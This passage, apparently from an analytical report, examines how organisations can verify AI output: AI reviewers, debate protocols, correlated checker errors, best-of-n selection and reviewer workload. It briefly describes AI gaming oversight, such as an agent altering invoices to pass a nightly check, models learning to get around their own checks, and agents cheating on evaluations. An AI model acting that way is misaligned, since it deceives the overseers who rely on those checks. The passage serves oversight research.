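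OpenAI designed its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even if it missed some real bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. Giving the reviewer access to the whole code base and letting it run the code helped it catch more bugs with fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by AI, and after 53% of its comments on human-written changes. These rates are only a rough measure of accuracy, because a programmer can act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

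In the newest test with planted errors, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering some sentences and deleting others. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing service, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that it was missing.

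GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. At five minutes per comment, an expert would need more than four hours per paper to judge them all. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were false alarms, and some of those about problems other than the planted errors may well have been right. The eleven reviewers he lists together made 3,641 comments, about seven times as many as GPT-5.5 alone, and caught 22 more planted errors. Someone would have to merge the duplicates before an expert could use such a list.

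The human can also judge the AI's claims wrongly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, if one rating in ten were wrong, only about a third of the experts' objections would be justified. They caught large errors more often than small ones, but still only 55% of the largest. Rating a teaching video is a matter of judgement, so a phone call or test run can't settle whether a rating is right.

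### Whether models check better than they produce

If AI models are better at checking work than at producing it, a company can use the same model for both jobs. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three versions of this gap in *The Future of Facts*. The factual gap is between recognising a fact and recalling it. The computational gap is between testing a solution and solving the problem. The aesthetic gap is being able to prefer good writing without being able to write it.

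To study the factual version, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it in answer to a question. After further training on unrelated facts, they also retained the ability to confirm the original facts better than the ability to state them. Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts such as old basketball scores.

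This advantage can also lead models to confirm outdated answers. When the researchers replaced the cure in the training data with a different one, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. An AI fact-checker that relies on memory could therefore approve a report that names a company's former chief executive as the current one. Looking the name up would avoid the problem, but it costs more than asking the model.

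The computational gap is harder to measure fairly. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in AI solutions to competition problems. Three of the strongest models of the time then judged the steps in their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem.

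This comparison makes checking look easier than it is. If a model gets 20% of its steps right, a checker that tossed a coin for each step would still judge 50% of them correctly. A better measure is the average of a checker's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on faulty ones. A coin toss scores 50% on this measure. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, so it could usually tell correct steps from faulty ones, while Llama 3.3 scored 54%. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the faulty ones. Weak checkers mostly fail by approving nearly everything, so they are easy to mistake for good ones when most of the work is correct.

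The advantage can also shrink when the checker has to say what would count as a correct answer. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models were better at judging whether each word fit the rule than at listing all the words that fit. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model includes wrong words or leaves out right ones. The largest model in the main series scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, and the gap was between 0.25 and 0.34 for all four model sizes in that series.

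Models evidently don't have a general advantage at checking. In the tests behind this finding, they had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Small models could also avoid the problem by writing one-line programs for the rule, and these programs scored close to 1. The same paper mentions earlier research on a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce things that they can't reliably judge.

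The gap is harder to close where no short rule exists. Several open models were good at judging whether a program was correct, yet the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mostly because their expected answers were wrong. Reasoning first reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. A team that lets AI write its tests should therefore run them on a program it knows to be correct, though a team that already has one may not need the AI to write another. Discarding the tests that rejected a known correct program cut wrongful rejections to about 5% or less for most models, but it also removed most of the tests.

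*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also reports an aesthetic gap in models. A small model wrote several short stories for each prompt and chose its favourite by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred these favourites to the small model's ordinary stories, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. But picking the better of two stories doesn't tell a human reviewer what is wrong with the other one. Saunders and colleagues had already found that models were better at detecting poor summaries than at naming a flaw in them, and that larger models didn't close that gap.

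### How a debate narrows a disagreement

If an author disputes a criticism, the human may not know which side is right. In an AI debate, the two sides keep arguing until their disagreement narrows to something small enough for the human to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large pull request.

One AI, the author, writes a pull request, and another, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function line by line to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one line, which calls a library. The author quotes the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers run a different version. The human judge reads this exchange, looks up which version the servers run, and decides the debate without reading the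 pull request.

An honest debater has an advantage here because any set of smaller claims that would together prove a false claim must include a false one. Suppose the author's claim depends on a million small steps. The author divides it into ten smaller claims that together would prove it. If the original claim is false, an honest critic picks a false one from the ten. The author then divides that claim into ten, and after six rounds they reach a single step. The judge reads six lists of ten claims, checks that each list would prove the claim it divides, and checks the last step. If the original claim is true, the critic can't find a false part to pick, and the author wins.

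Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018. They proved that with two perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. For example, to find out who can force a win in a game of limited length, the judge only has to watch the debaters play it once, perfectly, and check who won. The result depends on perfect play, which may take more computing power than anyone has.

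Leike described a related plan that builds up in levels. People first train AI assistants on tasks they can check themselves. They then use those assistants to check harder work, train new assistants on that work, and so on. He said it is hard to know which level a task belongs to. An assistant might recognise a task that people can't check and do whatever it likes.

### What happens when people judge debates

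In early experiments, debate helped human judges answer questions more accurately. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about a story that they couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had the text, and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters were AI models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

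Those judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could quote it to them. People who review expert work often lack the knowledge to understand the evidence when they see it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns each of up to 100 words.

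| Help the judges received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, right half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many false beliefs, while the single adviser didn't help. But individual judges were right 57.6% of the time after the debate, and guessing would have been right half the time. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the judges may have done no better than chance. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. The group vote is more promising, though it takes several people's time.

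When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. A company that wants to replace the human judge with a cheaper AI model therefore can't assume that debate will improve the model's accuracy.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues that compared several ways of supervising a stronger AI. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised AI became stronger.

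### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

The case for honest debaters assumes they can find the false part. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by dividing an easy question into hard ones. Researchers call the result an obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it turned up in debate experiments.

Cook's product of two 1,000-digit primes is easy to recognise as not prime but practically impossible to factor. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he could pick the right range every time, he could repeat the process and have the factor after about 334 rounds. The dishonest debater can't locate the false claim either, but he can make his argument without knowing where it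 is.

The judge can't side with the critic whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because the critic could say that about every correct argument. If she sides with the author whenever the critic fails to find an error, she will accept obfuscated arguments. One earlier proposal required the author to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. For a pull request, he would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, so the debate would no longer save much effort.

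Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not find a false one. Alice must then pick a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't show that any of his estimates is wrong, Bob wins.

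This puts the burden of proof on Alice. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can cast doubt on her conclusion by giving her claims low enough probabilities, and she cannot show which of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using only about as much computing power as she does.

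Even an honest Alice can lose unless her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. Suppose a program's author offers ten independent tests, each with a 90% chance of being sound. The conclusion has a 35% chance of holding if it needs all ten to be sound, but a 93% chance if any eight are enough. Alice therefore has to find an argument with some redundancy, whose parts she can defend. Some true claims may have no such argument, and the method rejects them, giving up some usefulness for safety.

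The method also assumes that human judgements are reliable once the debate reaches a small enough claim, and that training produces debaters who play close to their best strategies. The theory behind the method itself needs careful checking. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

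### When the producer and the checker make the same mistakes

An AI checker provides much less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the AI whose work it checks. Suppose a producer gets ten answers in a hundred wrong, and a checker misses one error in ten in general tests. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the errors, an average of one wrong answer in a hundred gets through. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses all five of those and an average of 0.5 of the other five, so 5.5 get through. A checker that catches 90% of errors in general tests can therefore catch fewer than half of a particular producer's errors.

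Several of the experiments described above provide evidence of shared errors. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching faulty steps in its own solutions than in those of the two other models. But its errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so part of the reason is probably that they were subtle. Litvak ran the same models on the same papers three times. The repetitions didn't reveal additional errors, but combining different models did.

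Taking a vote among one model's repeated judgements has a similar weakness. Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 quick judgements from a small model and got almost no improvement over a single judgement. Letting the model reason at greater length about each step raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100. A second judgement from a different company's model is probably more useful than ten from the same model, but models from different companies can still miss the same errors. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models were six to seven times better at spotting wrong items added to an answer key than at spotting correct items removed from it.

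OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, and they find it reassuring that programmers act on its comments at similar rates for AI-written and human-written code. But a flaw that the reviewer never comments on doesn't affect those rates. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

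A checker can also be misled by information about the work. After Lijo misled an AI reviewer about the error rate in financial briefs, it mostly stopped checking them. When he told it to treat the stated rate as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing. He cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning it about them did not. It may be safer to withhold a producer's claims about its own reliability than to ask the checker to ignore them.

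### Picking the best of many with an imperfect check

Because AI output costs little to generate, a company can generate many candidates, score them automatically and give a person only the highest-scoring one to check. How much this helps depends on how accurately the scores reflect quality.

Suppose that candidates' quality and scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a useless one. A candidate's quality then equals ρ times its score, plus a remainder that is unrelated to the score and averages zero. The expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate is therefore ρ times the expected top score, whereas with a perfect check it would equal the expected top score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) uses this result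 to describe how an imperfect check wastes computing power.

Using a perfect check to choose among ten candidates gives one that is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a random candidate. A check whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gives half that improvement, and needs about 570 candidates to match what the perfect check achieves with ten. Generating that many may be affordable when each candidate costs a few cents.

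In this model, adding more candidates always helps, but by less each time. Real checks can behave worse because their mistakes don't follow a bell curve. A judge may have a blind spot that gives a few bad candidates very high scores. Suppose a check measures quality perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 gets the top score despite being only of average quality.

| Candidates | Perfect check | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect except for 1 in 1,000 |
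|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With ten candidates, the flawed check in the last column is almost as good as a perfect one. With 10,000, it is almost certain to pick a candidate that it rates too highly, and the company might as well choose at random. A test on a small number of candidates wouldn't reveal this problem.

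Reddy M and Karmakar observed this kind of decline in a small experiment. The task was to find a hidden four-step program, and a candidate's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. The researchers picked the best candidate either by running each one or by using a learned judge that scored candidates only on which operations they contained and which were adjacent. With 2,048 candidates, the winner's average quality was 0.83 when they ran each one. With the learned judge, the winner's average quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the judge's scores kept rising.

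Quality under the learned judge doesn't always decline. In a much larger set of possible programs, it levelled off. Correlation can also be a poor guide to a judge's performance. Real AI judges of code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with test results, but with 32 candidates they still achieved 74% of what a perfect check would have, because they were good at recognising the best candidates.

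Training against a judge is riskier than choosing among finished candidates, because training makes outputs that the judge overrates more common. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories that would score well on a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose steadily towards the maximum, but comparisons by a stronger model showed no consistent improvement over the original model's stories. Adding a new criterion every 100 training steps, and comparing stories in pairs instead of scoring them one by one, let the model keep improving for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

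Another remedy is to check some of the output properly and use the results to correct the judge. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned judge, and the model's true score fell by 90% while the judge's scores rose. When they ran 10% of the outputs and retrained the judge on the results, the true score was six times as high as with the fixed judge. Checking outputs the judge had picked was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones, because the judge's picks are the outputs it is most likely to have overrated. A company could use human reviewers in the same way, but a person may need hours to check one highly rated report, while a computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second.

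## Matching review to the rate of production

Reviewers can fall behind an AI system because its work is too hard for them to judge or because there is too much of it. A reviewer might study a subtle safety argument for a month and still not know whether it is right. Or she might be able to judge any one item in a morning but receive 400 a day.

A system that reasons no better than a person can still overwhelm its reviewers by being fast. Suppose it works 50 times as fast as a person, so that it does a year's work in about a week. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing, each week's output needs about five weeks of review. The system would then need five full-time reviewers, even if they could follow all of its arguments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that someone who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge a hundred agents running at once.

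To find out which problem she has, a manager can plant flaws in a few items and let her reviewers take as long as they like. If they find the flaws, more reviewers would help. If they don't, she needs to change how they check the work, for example by asking for certificates or using an AI critic.

One large task is harder to divide among people than many small ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, makes this point about production in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Similarly, a hundred people can share 1,000 short reviews, but if they split one very long review, somebody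 still has to check that the parts fit together.

### Working out the load

The number of reviewers a team needs equals the number of items per day times the hours each review takes, divided by the hours of review one person can do in a day.

METR's time horizons suggest a realistic size for the items. A time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. At a checking ratio of 0.1, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of review. Twenty such tasks a day need 54 hours of review, or nine reviewers working six hours each.

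Just a few agents can keep those nine people busy. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If they are five times as fast, each task takes an agent 5.4 hours, so five agents running day and night can complete twenty a day.

At the 50% horizon, half the output fails. Reviewers therefore spend 54 hours to get ten usable results, or 5.4 hours each. Delegating still saves a lot of time by the break-even rule, because the checking ratio of 0.1 is well below the acceptance rate of 0.5. But a firm with only three reviewers can't get most of that saving.

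METR found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The next table shows what happens if a firm keeps delegating twenty tasks a day at the limit of what agents can do, while the checking ratio and the reviewers' speed stay the same.

| Months from now | Length of each task (hours) | Review per task (hours) | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 3.6 | 54 | 5.4 | 18 |
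| 7.2 | 108 | 10.8 | 36 |
| 12 | 272 | 27.2 | 91 |

After a year, one review takes more than four days of a reviewer's time, as long as a whole task takes today, so each item has become harder to review and the total review time has also grown.

The review load grows here because the firm delegates more work in total. Twenty 27-hour tasks and two 270-hour tasks each add up to 540 hours of human work, and at the same checking ratio each set needs 54 hours of review. A longer time horizon adds to the load only if people delegate more as a result, which they probably will, since that is the main reason to buy a better agent.

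OpenAI has published a direct measure of this volume. Its agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers often run several agent sessions at once and that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. If researchers properly checked everything at a ratio of 0.1, review would take up 30% of their day. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27 it would take up 81%, and at one third it would take up the whole day. If the agents did ten days' work per human day, even a ratio of 0.1 would fill the day.

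### How reliable the inputs are

The checking ratio of 0.1 is an assumption. A computer can score the results of METR's standard tasks, so those tasks need hardly any human review. The ratio is meant for similar work that has no automatic score, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new task in which models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although the best model came close. While the acceptance rate is zero, checking such work takes time and yields nothing usable.

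The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change the number of reviewers from nine to four or 21. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the yearly growth from tenfold to about eightfold or thirteenfold.

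Steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, also need not mean steady progress in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The past trend is therefore an uncertain guide to when AI will be able to complete tasks of several hundred hours.

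The tasks agents can complete are also shorter in ordinary work than in METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived those estimates from another index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough, but the gap is large.

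Reviewing a three-hour task at a ratio of 0.1 takes 18 minutes, so one person could review twenty a day. But if the firm delegated 180 such tasks a day, it would again be delegating 540 hours of work and would need nine reviewers. A team can estimate its review load much better from its own records of how many items arrived last month and how long people spent reviewing them.

### Why reviewers need spare time

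Nine reviewers given exactly 54 hours of work would still fall behind, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Suppose items arrive at random and a team reviews them one at a time, averaging ten a day. In the simplest queueing model, where review times also vary at random, the average time from an item's arrival to its verdict is 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the average number of arrivals per day.

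| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a day adds 19% to the work but makes the average item take four times as long. At 10 arrivals a day, the team has just enough capacity on average, but it loses time whenever it runs out of items and can't recover that time on busy days. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two items a day. After 100 days, about 200 items are waiting, so a new item has about 20 days of work ahead of it.

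Spare capacity also determines how fast a team recovers from a surge. A team that can review ten items a day and normally gets eight needs about 20 days to clear 40 extra items that arrive at once. If it normally gets 9.5, it needs about 80 days.

Rejected work can use up a review team's spare capacity without anyone noticing, because revised items have to be reviewed again. Suppose a team can do ten reviews a day and receives eight new items a day. If a quarter of all reviews send the item back for revision, the team has to do 10.7 reviews a day. It can keep up only if fewer than one review in five sends an item back.

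The queue is shorter when reviews take similar amounts of time. If every review took the same time, the average turnaround at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from two days to about one. This is another reason to limit the size of pull requests, since one huge change delays everything behind it.

If review times grew as fast as METR's horizons, the team's capacity would fall from ten items a day to eight in about five weeks. If it was receiving eight items a day, it would go from a comfortable average turnaround of half a day to being overloaded. The same problem appears on a larger scale in Chen and Stratton's simulation, where software output levels off unless review also gets faster.

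In the model, reviewers keep reading properly however long the queue gets. In practice, they may clear the queue by approving things they haven't read, as some probably did at the software firm where unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. A short queue is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are keeping up. Planting flaws in the work is a better test, because reviewers who skim will miss more of them.

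### What firms can afford to check

The cost of a review is an input to these calculations. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu try to explain what determines that cost.

Their cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. It falls as computers improve and as firms collect more data. A task is worth automating once this cost is below the human wage. Their other formula gives the cost to verify the result:

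cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Experience means everything that lets an expert predict an outcome without waiting for it. The feedback delay counts toward the cost of checking even if the expert reads the work in an hour, because someone remains responsible for any hidden error until the results reveal it. The firm checks a task only if this cost is below its verification budget, the most it will pay to check that task.

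Suppose a checker earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10, and the budget is $500. The firm can afford to check work whose results appear within 50 hours. This includes a program that fails on its first day but not an investment that takes five years to pay off. A checker with twice the experience could handle delays of up to 100 hours for the same wage. But if experts like her are so scarce that she earns $300 an hour, the limit falls to 33 hours.

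The two costs divide tasks into four zones. The numbers in this table are an invented example with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 30 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 10 | Pure tacit zone: 30 |

The verifiable share is the share of all tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, which is 30% here. Agents do 60 of the 100 tasks, so half of their work gets checked. If computing becomes cheap enough to make all 100 tasks worth automating, but the cost of verification stays the same, the number of checked automated tasks rises from 30 to 40 and the number of unchecked ones rises from 30 to 60. The model's main prediction is that cheaper automation mostly adds unchecked work once firms have automated the tasks that are easy to verify.

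It also predicts that checking will get more expensive as agents take over routine work. Experience grows when people do tasks or practise them, and it fades at a constant rate. If people spend half their time on such work and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at 5. If they spend only a tenth of their time on it because agents do the rest, their experience settles at 1, and each check costs five times as much at the same wage. Simulated practice could make up the difference. However, the equation doesn't include what people learn by reviewing.

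Several of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. In the model, the cost to verify doesn't depend on the work's length or complexity, so a one-page memo and a 199-page manuscript cost the same to check if their faults would appear equally fast. But reading has been the main expense for most of the papers, reports and code changes that people have measured. Multiplying a scientist's wage by a three-month wait for an experiment also makes sense only if the result represents the risk she carries and not her hours, because she can work on something else in the meantime.

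The model also hasn't been calibrated to data. Catalini, Hui and Wu treat wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. Experience has no natural unit, and they assume that shared errors impose a large penalty on using AI to check AI. A firm can therefore use the model to see how a change might affect the verifiable share, but not to find out what that share is today.

Its most practical suggestion is to shorten the feedback delay with better measurement, such as audited records of what agents did, registers of past failures and continuous monitoring. Suppose a firm discovers payment errors only at its annual audit, after about 2,000 working hours. If it starts comparing payments with invoices every night, it will find most errors within eight working hours. Under the formula, this cuts the cost to verify by a factor of 250. The true saving would be much smaller,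 because someone still has to investigate the mismatches, but errors would have far less time to accumulate.

An agent might learn to pass the nightly comparison by altering the invoices, just as it might learn to cheat on software tests. The annual audit might then be the first real check.

### Choosing what to review

Few firms have enough staff time to review everything. If an AI system produces 10,000 items and each takes half an hour to check, full review takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. That can be worthwhile when any missed error would be disastrous. For most work, a firm has to choose which items to check.

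A random sample shows how common faults are. Suppose reviewers spend 150 hours checking 300 items and find no faults. If 1% of all items were faulty, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. If reviewers catch only 80% of the faults in the items they check, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

But a fault rate just below 1% still leaves nearly 100 faulty items among the 10,000. If only one item is disastrous, the sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read 9,500 items. Random samples therefore give almost no protection against a rare catastrophe. They suit work where each fault does little harm, such as labelling photographs, and reviewers can also use them to detect when a whole batch is bad.

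Risk-based selection works better than random selection if somebody can tell which items are dangerous. Suppose a firm picks 500 items that involve payments or security, and this method catches nine in ten dangerous items. Reviewing those 500 takes 250 hours and gives a reviewer a 90% chance of seeing the disastrous one, compared with 5% for 500 items picked at random.

METR uses this kind of selection in its own work. To test a model, it runs the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag the runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people then check the flagged runs.

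The firm should also check a random sample of the unflagged items, because otherwise it won't find out what its selection method misses. If it checks 300 of the 9,500 unflagged items at random and finds no faults, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 95 of the 9,500 are faulty. If reviewers find a serious fault, they can look for others like it and change the selection method. Random checks matter most when the same AI model both produces the work and flags it.

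A team can slow production and still finish almost as much work. If it receives 12 items a day but can review only 10, it finishes 10 and its backlog keeps growing. If it limits arrivals to 9, it finishes one fewer item a day, but the average item gets a verdict in one day. The producing agents can use the time they save to test their own work or discard weak attempts.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a formula for how much agent work to allow. The limit is the amount of bad work the firm can tolerate, divided by the product of the share of work that goes unverified and the degree to which it departs from what people intended. If half the work goes unverified, 2% of that half is wrong and the firm can tolerate five hours of bad work a day, the limit is 500 hours of agent work a day. Halving either factor doubles the limit. The firm has to estimate the error rate in work it hasn't checked,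 so it would need a random sample for this too.

In a reversible release, the firm puts work into use before fully reviewing it but keeps a way to undo it. This reduces the loss from each missed error, not the number of errors. In the earlier example of a two-hour task, checking stopped being worthwhile once the loss fell below 245 minutes. If restoring the old version cuts the loss from 1,200 minutes to 100, the firm can accept that kind of work unchecked and use its reviewers elsewhere. Somebody still has to notice the fault in time, and some errors, such as leaking a password or paying a fraudster, can't be undone.

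A firm can combine these methods. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 items would be impossible to undo and another 500 look risky. Reviewing those 700, plus a random 300 of the remaining 9,300, takes 500 hours, a tenth of the time for full review. The firm would then have to make sure it could reverse everything else. If it had wrongly classed one irreversible item as safe, a reviewer would again have only about a 3% chance of seeing it before release.
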